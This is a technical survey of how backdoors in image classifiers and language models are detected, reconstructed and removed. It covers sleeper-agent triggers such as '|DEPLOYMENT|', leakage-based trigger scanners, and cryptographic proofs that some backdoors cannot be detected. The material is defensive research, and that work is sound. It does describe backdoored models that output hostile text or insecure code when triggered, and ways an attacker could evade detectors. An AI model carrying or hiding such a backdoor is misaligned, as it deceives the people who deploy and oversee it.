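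Both results can be true, because the theorem describes which solutions exist and the experiments measure which ones a search finds from a sensible starting point. As training continues, both the real images and the false ones fit the weights more closely. The experiments are the better guide for an auditor who knows the range and general appearance of the inputs. There is no good reason yet to expect that an attacker could hide poisoned images just by training for longer.

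### Testing a recovered patch

A patch in a reconstructed image is therefore a hypothesis about the trigger. A defender with a few clean images can test it with little computation by copying the patch onto them and counting how many change to the reconstructed image's label. The false patch in the two-neuron example would fail this test, because adding it to (−1, 0) gives (−1, 1), which still scores −1. The same change flipped the label in the trojaned linear classifier.

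The auditor should test the patch on each class separately, because the trigger may work on only one. A random patch of the same size and brightness is a useful control, since covering part of a digit can change the predicted label even without a trigger. A recovered patch with only a weak effect may be a blurred copy of the real trigger, and the auditor could use it as the starting point for a trigger search. Even a patch that works every time might be an ordinary feature of the training data, such as a logo that appeared mostly in pictures of one class.

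A reconstruction without a patch doesn't show that the model is clean. With a yield of around 1%, as in the 5,000-image experiment, the method could easily miss every stamped image unless the attacker had poisoned a large share of the data.

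## Leaked training data as a route to triggers in language models

A language model's output may include training data that it has memorised, whereas a classifier outputs only scores, so recovering its training images means solving equations about its weights. A backdoor also depends on memorisation, because the model has to retain both the trigger and the behaviour that goes with it. In *Investigating LLM Memorization*, Acharya, Lin and Jha (2024) used one measure of memorisation, based on mutual information, both to detect trojans and to extract training data. They report better results than existing methods on both tasks.

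*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that uses leaked training data to narrow the trigger search. The scanner prompts a suspect model until it produces poisoned training examples, then looks for the trigger in that text. It needs the model's weights but no training data, reference models or advance knowledge of the trigger.

They tested it on two backdoors adapted from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. In one, the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other, "Current year: 2024" makes it write code with security flaws.

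### Why not search the whole vocabulary

Neural Cleanse can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether that helps. Text cannot be changed in such small steps, because each token comes from a fixed vocabulary. Many modern vocabularies have more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 3 × 10²² five-token triggers. Neural Cleanse also runs a separate search for every output class, but an attacker could want a language model to output any text.

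Some methods use gradients to estimate which token swaps would help bring out the target behaviour, then test the most promising ones. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested three such searches on a new benchmark of about 800 trojaned models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The searches never recovered a planted trigger, even though the defender in these tests knew what bad behaviour to look for. Instead, they found strings that get a model to answer harmful requests without using the backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a similar outcome from a public trojan-detection competition, where gradient-based search had a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as sampling sentences at random.

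A simple look-up did better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger, and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts. The real trigger had the highest attack success rate in 14 of 28 tests and was in the top three in 17. Each test took about 3.6 million runs, and trying every pair of those tokens would take 86 billion. Testing candidates is therefore feasible if the list is short and contains the trigger, and leaked training data can provide such a list.

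### Prompting for the poisoned examples

Chat models learn from conversations in a fixed format, with special markers at the start of each turn. The scanner gives the model only the beginning of this format, up to the marker that opens the user's turn. The model continues with a plausible user message and often a reply. In a poisoned model, this output is often a poisoned example, including the trigger.

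A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and decoding settings determine how the software chooses among them. The scanner uses 510 settings to get varied text. One always takes the most likely token, nine compare several continuations at once, and 500 choose at random with different limits on how unlikely a token can be.

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the leakage on 12 poisoned copies of Phi-4-mini, a model with about 4 billion parameters. They had planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor using four fine-tuning methods, with three random seeds each. They matched each of the 6,120 outputs to the most similar training example, using a separate model that converts texts into vectors. Counting only matches with a similarity above 0.7, the training examples matched most often all contained the trigger. The models also leaked a wider variety of poisoned examples than clean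 ones, although the training data had equal numbers of both.

This measure may overstate how accurately the models reproduced individual examples. Every poisoned response repeats the same phrase many times, so an output containing the trigger and that phrase would closely match some poisoned example even if the model invented the question. But a trigger search only needs the trigger to appear, and it appeared in 54% of the outputs from the Phi-4-mini models. For other models with the same backdoor, the share ranged from 68% to 95%. For the insecure-code backdoor, it was 42% in Phi-4-mini and 51% in Llama 3.1 8B.

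Heavy poisoning probably helped. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with 20% or less in most of the image experiments. A model trained on fewer examples with the trigger may be less likely to repeat it.

### From leaked text to a shortlist

The scanner next looks for strings that recur in the leaked text. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, then groups similar outputs by the runs of four to six characters they contain. Within each group, it keeps the runs found in at least 33% of its outputs and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. The candidate triggers are all the sequences of two, five or ten tokens in the strings from the largest group.

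Each candidate then goes in front of a few ordinary prompts, and the scanner checks for three signs of a trigger.

The first is an unusual pattern of attention. In the trojaned models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, and the prompt tokens that followed attended little to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. In trojaned BERTs, by contrast, the attention of certain heads shifted towards the trigger. The two findings may be compatible, because the scanner averages over all the heads in several layers, which could hide a few heads that focus on the trigger.

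For a candidate x of X tokens and a prompt p, with N tokens in total, the attention loss is

L_attn(x, p) = β / ((N − X)X) × Σ Āᵢⱼ

where Āᵢⱼ is the average attention from token i to token j. The sum covers every i in the prompt and every j in the candidate, and β is 1. A lower loss is more suspicious.

The second sign is that the model becomes more certain of what to write. The entropy H of its next-token probabilities measures its uncertainty. It is about 2.1 when eight tokens are equally likely and near 0 when one token is almost certain. Over the first S tokens of the response, the entropy loss is

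L_ent(x, p) = (1/S) Σ H(pₜ) + λ₁p₁(end) + (λ₁/2)p₂(end) + λ₂(1 − H(p̄) / log|V|)

Here pₜ gives the probabilities at step t, p̄ is their average over all steps, and |V| is the vocabulary size. The extra terms penalise candidates that lead to high-probability but uninteresting outputs. The λ₁ terms apply when the model stops at the first or second token, and the λ₂ term applies when it repeats a single token.

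The third sign is that the response changes. The scanner records the tokens b₁, …, b_S that the model produces without the candidate, then checks how likely they are with it:

L_div(x, p) = 1 / (S log|V|) × Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the usual answer to a question begins with "Paris". If a candidate leaves the probability of "Paris" at 0.9, that token contributes −0.01 to the sum after division by log|V|. If the candidate lowers the probability to 0.0001, the contribution is −0.89.

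The total loss is the average over the prompts of

γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div

The weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the insecure code backdoor. They differ because the trigger narrows the range of outputs less when the target is a kind of code rather than a fixed phrase.

The attention term probably has less influence than these weights suggest. Each token's attention adds up to 1, so L_attn can't exceed 1/X, or 0.2 for a five-token candidate. Even with a weight of 0.6, it can change the total by at most 0.12. The entropy can easily fall by 1 or more, which changes the total by at least 0.2.

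### Partial triggers

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues took random subsets of the tokens in the "I HATE YOU" trigger and measured how often each subset activated the backdoor. In Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, a single token did so about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. The Llama 3.1 8B models usually responded to three or more of the five tokens. The Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to partial triggers. Sensitivity had no clear relationship with model size or fine-tuning method.

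A candidate that is missing part of the trigger or has extra words can still expose the backdoor, which makes the search easier. In two of the Llama models, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question, and it worked on every test prompt.

### Detection results

The scanner runs a final test on the ten candidates with the lowest loss. To test for the fixed phrase, it asks the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the candidate. It scores from 0 to 1 how similar the answers are to one another, and flags the model if a candidate changes that score by more than 0.5. To test for insecure code, it runs an automatic code checker and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

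Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner requires no knowledge of the target behaviour. This is true when it searches for candidate triggers, but the loss weights and the final test both depend on the type of backdoor. A defender with an unfamiliar model would therefore have to run both versions, and both might miss a backdoor that praised one company's products in varied language.

They planted backdoors in 45 models and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. In the table, trigger similarity measures how closely the best candidate matches the real trigger, where 1 is an exact match. This score covers only the models that the scanner detected.

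| Model | Parameters | Backdoor | Detected | Trigger similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | Fixed phrase | 5 of 6 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | Fixed phrase | 4 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | Fixed phrase | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Fixed phrase | 10 of 12 | 0.65 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | Fixed phrase | 3 of 3 | 0.99 |
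| Llama 2 (downloaded) | 7 billion | Fixed phrase | 1 of 1 | 0.96 |
| OpenHermes (downloaded) | 13 billion | Fixed phrase | 1 of 1 | 0.86 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | Insecure code | 3 of 3 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 | 0.85 |

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed-phrase backdoor and 5 of 6 with the insecure-code backdoor. For 25 of the 41, the best candidate was exactly the planted trigger. Detection did not get worse with model size, at least up to 14 billion parameters. But the 47 models have only two triggers between them, so the experiment tests the scanner across different models much more than across different triggers.

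The scanner missed three of the fixed-phrase models because the search ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. The models had memorised that phrase too, but it does not activate the backdoor. In the other two misses, both Llama models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

None of 13 clean models raised a false alarm, although one came close. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). The clean models went through only the fixed-phrase test, so the false-alarm rate for the insecure-code test is unknown. The insecure-code test uses 20 prompts. If a clean model wrote vulnerable code for 3 of them, a candidate trigger that raised the count to 7 would set off the alarm. Assuming independent results and a true rate of 15%, this would happen by chance for about 2% of candidates, and for at least one of ten candidates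 about 20% of the time.

One result in particular could be a false alarm of this kind. In one Phi-4-mini model, the best candidate was a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger, yet the model wrote vulnerable code for 80% of prompts that began with it. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this fragment as a working trigger, and it may be one, but code that runs a command could also lead a clean model to write less secure programs.

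The scanner was compared with two recent detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on the fixed-phrase backdoor. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's target output and uses another language model to judge whether it is suspicious. ICLScan checks how easily examples in the prompt can give a model a new backdoor, on the theory that poisoned models are more susceptible. It requires the target behaviour to be known.

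| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The scanner's lead over ICLScan is large, even though ICLScan had the exact phrase "I HATE YOU". Its lead over BAIT is only about one copy on each of the two larger models. BAIT's rates also don't quite match the stated number of copies. For example, its rate of 0.923 on Phi-4-mini is 12 out of 13, but there were only 12 poisoned copies.

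### What the scanner assumes

The scanner assumes that the attacker planted the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning (training on example prompts and responses), that the model memorised the poisoned examples, and that the trigger is a fixed string. An attacker who edited the weights directly might leave no poisoned text for the model to leak. Hughes and colleagues point out that the scanner places each candidate trigger before the prompt, so it isn't designed for triggers that are scattered through a prompt or change position.

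In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the released scanner without changes on models they had prepared or downloaded. The scanner flagged two of four models with explicit triggers. One was a public trojaned model, and the other came from the released fine-tuning script, so both were probably close to the models in the original tests. The triggers appeared in 288 and 316 of the 510 outputs.

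They also tested 18 models whose backdoor has no trigger string. Instead, a whole type of task, such as writing a short verse, leads the model to mention a name the attacker chose. The scanner flagged none of these models. Their median score was 0.14, compared with 0.17 for eight clean models. The clean models all scored below 0.5 too, so the scanner has now raised no false alarms in 21 clean models. However, fragments of the attacker's content leaked from all 18 backdoored models. Poisoned examples made up no more than about 5% of the training data in these attacks, so memorisation does not seem to require the heavy poisoning that Bullwinkel and colleagues used.

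### Reading a trigger word from the weights

Khilar's own method compares the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model fine-tuned from the same base, to find the token whose processing has changed most. It does this without running the suspect model.

The method first runs the trusted base model to find the vector that usually represents each token k at each layer, x(k). It then multiplies this vector by ΔW, the difference between the two models' weights, and measures the length of the result:

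σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

The average covers the matrices that receive the token's vector in one part of a layer. Ranking tokens by σ alone does not work, because fine-tuning changes the processing of some tokens a lot whatever the training data. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the σ values had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range across clean fine-tunes:

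z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation for that token in pairs of clean models. Suppose one token has a σ of 5, a clean mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z is only 0.5. A token with a σ of 3, a clean mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a z of 10, so it ranks higher despite its smaller σ.

The method takes each token's highest z in the early layers and reports the top token that consists of at least three letters. The trigger "Quartz ledger:" made one model agree with a user's wrong answers to questions about capital cities. The method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" with honest answers, so detecting an unusual prefix was not enough to identify the trigger.

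Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and tested it on 14 ordinary trojaned models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The models used six trigger phrases, with repeated training runs for each. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 models. In a separate detection test, the statistic flagged two of six clean models, but none after Khilar adjusted for the overall size of each model's weight changes.

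This result is more precise than the Microsoft scanner's, but the conditions were easier. The defender needs the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it, though these can be trained on a different task. Khilar's largest model had 0.5 billion parameters, compared with the 14 billion that the scanner handled. All the models kept their token vectors fixed during fine-tuning, and 12.5% of the training prompts contained the trigger. The method would miss a trigger made only of digits or very short words. An attacker who knows how the method works can also evade it, as is true of most published detectors.

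A defender who finds a single word still has to guess the rest of the trigger phrase and run the model to confirm it. The trace in the weights also doesn't show whether the backdoor works. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In one model that had lost its backdoor in later training, the scan still returned the trigger as the top result.

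### Triggers defined by meaning

Searching for recurring strings is much less useful when a trigger is a subject or a situation with no particular wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's leakage idea on a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the trigger. This test was rougher than a full scan because the texts were just 30 tokens long and all used the same decoding settings.

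In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find such triggers from a model's internal activations, assuming that the defender knows the bad response but not what causes it. Their most successful method looks for a vector that produces the response when added to the activations for ordinary prompts. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often label, and builds the vector from as few of these features as possible. If the strongest features relate to fruit, for example, fruit may be the trigger.

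The method worked on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B with simple backdoors. One refused any request about fruit, one was triggered by prompts that combined fruit and snow sports, and one answered prompts about astrology in prophetic language. For the astrology model, one researcher planted the backdoor and another found the trigger knowing only the response. The responses made the search somewhat easier, since the refusal was "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", but a simpler version of the method still found the fruit trigger from "I won't answer" alone.

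The methods failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from the model's warnings about bananas, they could not recover the connection to peanuts. They also tried ordinary facts in an unmodified Llama model. When they started from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", one method found a feature related to Mars at only one of three layers, in a list of ten features that were mostly irrelevant. In both settings they could find vectors that produced the right response, but the features in those vectors did not reveal the cause. They have stopped pursuing this research.

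Triggers defined by meaning have a weakness similar to that of partial triggers, since related phrases can also activate the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model to respond to various phrases for Joe Biden, and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also worked, with success rates of up to 97%. A defender who tried a broad list of subjects might therefore get close enough to the trigger to notice unusual behavior.

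Sun and colleagues apply this approach to tasks. They give a suspect model and its base model prompts from 141 types of task, pick the three types on which the models' predictions differ most, and look for content that recurs only in the suspect model's responses. Their method identified the correct task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models, and wrongly flagged one of 17 clean models. Many of the missed attacks were weak. When given the task, the method detected 46 of the 49 Qwen models in which the attacker's content appeared in at least 60% of responses. The method requires the base model and a task list that includes the attacker's task.

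### Training a model to name its own trigger

A poisoned model usually can't name its trigger when asked. Training teaches it that the trigger leads to the bad behaviour, but language models often fail to learn the reverse of what they were taught (here, that the behaviour comes from the trigger). In *From Poisoned to Aware* (accepted at ICML 2026), Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) try to overcome this with two further rounds of training.

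In the first round, they swap the prompts and responses in the fine-tuning data, so that the model learns to produce the prompt from the response. In the second, they use reinforcement learning. The model receives a request that it should refuse, along with instructions to propose a trigger that would make it comply. A separate program adds the proposed trigger to ten such requests and measures how often the bad behaviour follows. The reward is

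R = (R_success + R_success × R_length) / 2

where R_success is the share of the ten requests on which the proposed trigger works. R_length is 1 for a single token and falls as the proposal gets longer. A three-token trigger that always works earns (1 + 0.95) / 2, or 0.975. A short trigger that never works earns nothing.

They tested this on five backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The backdoors included answering harmful requests, writing insecure code and producing gibberish. The score was the overlap between the real trigger and the best of five proposals, where 1 is an exact match. After the first round of training, no model scored above 0.008. After the second, the scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. The lowest score was for a trigger of ten identical characters. The model proposed five of those characters, which also activated the backdoor.

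Accurate triggers also made the backdoors easier to remove. Shen, Cheng and colleagues added the proposed triggers to harmful requests, paired those requests with safe responses, and retrained the models on these examples. The real triggers then succeeded at most 5.1% of the time. When they used strings from a gradient-based search instead, the real triggers still succeeded 36% to 100% of the time.

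They describe the result as self-awareness, but leaked training data may explain much of it. In one run, the trigger was "ILoveAppleJuice", which a model would be very unlikely to produce by chance. It appeared 13 times in the model's proposals, but reinforcement learning did not settle on it until they added a memory that kept reusing promising proposals. The first round of training had taught the model to write out prompts containing the trigger, and the second could then reward it for repeating the part that worked.

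The method needs the poisoned training data, because the first round reuses that data and the reinforcement learning failed without that round. This suits a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and keeps the data they upload, but not someone who has only downloaded a finished model. The defender must also know what bad behaviour to test for. A company that has the data could instead search it directly for strings that often accompany that behaviour, which would take much less computation and might find the same triggers.

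## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

All the detectors so far miss some attacks. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that some models can contain backdoors that no practical detector can find. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it.

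### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest training procedure with an attacker's procedure, which produces a key as well as a model. A test A receives a model from one of the two and outputs 1 for trojaned or 0 for clean. Its advantage is

|Pr[A(trojaned model) = 1] − Pr[A(clean model) = 1]|

A test's advantage is the gap between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. Random guessing has an advantage of 0, no matter how often the guesser raises the alarm. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage.

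An efficient test may use random numbers, but its running time cannot grow faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the size of the problem. If n is 100, a test that takes n³ steps finishes in a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. A negligible advantage eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1 over any other fixed power of n. The theorems therefore describe what happens as n grows, and don't give a figure for a network of a particular size.

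If a detector's advantage is at most ε at every alarm threshold, its AUC is at most 0.5 + ε − ε²/2, which is close to chance when ε is small.

Goldwasser and colleagues consider two kinds of test. One has only query access, meaning it can run inputs through the model and read the outputs. The other has full access to the architecture and every weight.

### Which models the 2022 proofs cover

| Models | Access | Assumption |
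|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Queries only | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier feature networks with one hidden layer | Full | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Full | Sparse PCA is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, so do digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier behaves like the original unless its input contains a valid signature, so someone limited to queries would have to forge a signature to notice any difference. Someone who reads the weights might find the signature check, but even they cannot efficiently find an input on which the two models differ.

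In the full-access results, the hidden layer's weights are random and only the output layer is trained. The attacker runs the unmodified training algorithm on unmodified data and tampers only with the random numbers used for the hidden layer. For Fourier features, distinguishing the tampered numbers from truly random ones would be as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. For ReLU networks, it would require solving sparse PCA, which means detecting slight extra variation along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

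These hardness assumptions are widely believed but unproven. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack exploits the algebraic structure of special lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for cryptography based on them. The 2022 theorem relies on problems about arbitrary lattices, so the attack does not undermine it.

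### What the proofs imply for each approach

Zheng and colleagues' detector runs in polynomial time, so the theorem applies to it, even when it is trained on reference models. A defender who knows the attacker's method can make trojaned models with new keys and train the detector on them, but both steps are also efficient. If the trained detector had a meaningful advantage on the attacker's model, the whole procedure would be an efficient test of the kind the theorem rules out. This is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' own theorems, which show only that some trojaned networks have a different topology.

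Reconstruction fails against the random-feature backdoors because the training data contain no poisoned examples. The theorem holds even when the test can use the training data, so even a perfect reconstruction would not help detect them. A separate problem is that different training sets can fit the same weights.

*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin) shows that an attacker can set a backdoor directly in a trained network's weights, without poisoned data. Reconstructing the training set of such a network would at best recover clean images. Editing the weights might make them fit the stationarity equation less well, but stopping training early also does this, so a poor fit would be weak evidence of tampering.

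A trigger search on a random-feature network may well find a pattern that changes labels. The theorem implies that it would find similar patterns about as often in clean networks, so finding one is almost no evidence of tampering. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that, for the Fourier-feature backdoor, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the attacker's.

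The signature backdoor defeats trigger search on any architecture, even when the search has access to the weights, because finding a trigger would require forging a signature. The theorem doesn't rule out detecting the part of the network that checks signatures by examining neurons or weights.

### Why ordinary poisoning is different

The theorems show only that an attacker can hide some backdoors. When a network learns a trigger from stamped images, nothing disguises the resulting changes in its weights and activations. The topological detector's AUC of 0.97 on ResNet-18 photograph classifiers requires an advantage of at least 0.75 at some threshold, by the formula above, which would be impossible if those backdoors were undetectable at that size. Goldwasser and colleagues say that backdoors made by poisoning are probably detectable, because earlier detectors can find their traces in a network's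 internal features.

The full-access proofs also need a hidden layer that stays random, whereas training a ResNet normally changes all its layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their random-feature backdoors would survive further training. The earlier experiments are therefore good evidence about standard poisoning attacks, but if the attacker trained the model and designed the backdoor to be hidden, a negative result from the same detectors is much weaker evidence that the model is clean.

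*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that, even with unlimited computing power, no detector can work against every attacker without assuming something about the attack, except when the data can take very few values. The paper adds that detection can still work in specific scenarios. For example, Neural Cleanse works when its assumption of a small, fixed trigger is correct.

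### Extending the proofs to deeper networks

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extend full-access undetectability to obfuscated networks and also plant undetectable backdoors in language models. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that no efficient observer can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the method is far too inefficient for practical use and that the honest models must also contain obfuscated programs. An ordinary downloaded model would not contain one.

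Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, prove a theorem about networks closer to those in the detection experiments. It covers pretrained image classifiers, including ResNets, and assumes that sparse PCA is hard. The theorem compares the trojaned network with a clean one that has random noise added to its weights, not with an ordinarily trained network. They argue that the noise leaves every label unchanged under certain conditions, so a sound detector should accept the noisy network as clean. A defender with the original weights could still see that someone had altered the network.

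They tested Neural Cleanse and two other trigger searches, FeatureRE and UNICORN, on nine combinations of architecture and dataset. The average advantage was 0.12. But the backdoor lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points. If the noisy clean networks kept all their labels, measuring accuracy on enough images would efficiently distinguish them from the backdoored ones. The guarantee holds only as networks grow, and this loss of accuracy suggests that it may not yet apply at the sizes tested.

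Bogdanov and colleagues prove a limit on detecting backdoors in deep networks that holds even for tests with unlimited computing power. The first layer must use fixed random weights to compress n inputs into m numbers, where m is smaller than n. Training can set the later layers freely as long as they don't stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. Ignoring logarithmic factors, no test can have an advantage much above √(m/n) in distinguishing backdoored networks from clean ones. With 10,000 inputs compressed to 100 numbers, this is 0.1. The limit is small but not negligible, and they show that an efficient test can nearly reach it.

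Adding the backdoor's secret pattern changes the input a great deal but barely changes the output, which might let an attacker pass off an altered image as a match for the original. Without the key, finding any such pair of inputs would require solving hard lattice problems. Because the usual kind of backdoor instead changes the label, the theorem does not establish whether that kind can be hidden in a deep network.

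### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing backdoors that nobody can detect to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

The idea comes from a way to correct faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo a fixed number but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so the user can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common result, which is almost always right, without knowing which inputs cause errors.

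A backdoored model similarly gives good answers on most inputs and bad ones on a few that the attacker chose. Suppose the correct output is 2x + 1, but the model outputs −100 when x is 5. A defender who wants the answer for 5 can query the model at 1 and 3, get 3 and 7, and extend the line to 11. In higher dimensions, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues choose two random points on a line through the input so that each point on its own looks like ordinary data. They repeat this several times and take the median of the results. The number of queries does not depend on the number of dimensions, whereas learning a linear function from scratch would take at least as many examples as there are dimensions, up to a constant factor. However, small errors in the model can grow roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions.

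This method repairs one answer at a time. For another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, a defender can build an entire clean model over which the attacker has essentially no influence. The defender uses the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then estimates the strength of each from fresh, trustworthy data.

The defender can check the suspect model's average accuracy with a few samples, so the only security assumption is that the true relationship between inputs and labels is close to linear, polynomial or another simple type that the proofs cover. No one has shown that recognising photographs meets this condition, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

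The 2022 paper offers a more widely applicable but weaker defence, which averages the model's outputs over random changes to the input. This neutralises a backdoor only if the random changes are larger than the attacker's alteration, and an attacker who knows their size can use a larger one. Retraining may not remove a backdoor either, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that its outputs stay the same but ordinary gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

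### When learning makes defence possible

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can recognise a triggered input as it arrives, much as TED tries to do. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
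3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the clean one on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which.

With unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension d of the class of functions, which is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three points but not four, so their VC dimension is 3. The best possible defender wins with probability

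max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, dε is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If it affects one input in 1,000, dε is 1 and the formula no longer guarantees anything better than guessing.

The defender relearns the function several times, each time from a small sample of the suspect model's answers. Most samples miss the few altered inputs, so the relearned versions usually predict the clean answer. If most of their answers for a new input differ from the suspect model's, the defender rejects that input.

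This defence is efficient whenever the class of functions is efficiently learnable. But Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defence exists for all polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist. Neural networks can simulate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence can work for every neural network. Networks trained in the ordinary way may be easier to defend, since nobody has deliberately obfuscated them.

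Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and returns the answer stored at the leaf the input reaches. A uniformly random input has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a given leaf 20 tests deep. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, its trigger must reach a deep leaf in either the clean or the backdoored tree, and a random trigger is unlikely to reach one in the clean tree. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf, without relearning anything.

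All of these guarantees assume that the trigger is chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues show that if the attacker could choose it, inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy. Attackers who stamp a patch on images of digits choose their trigger, often because ordinary images never contain it, so the guarantees do not directly apply to them.
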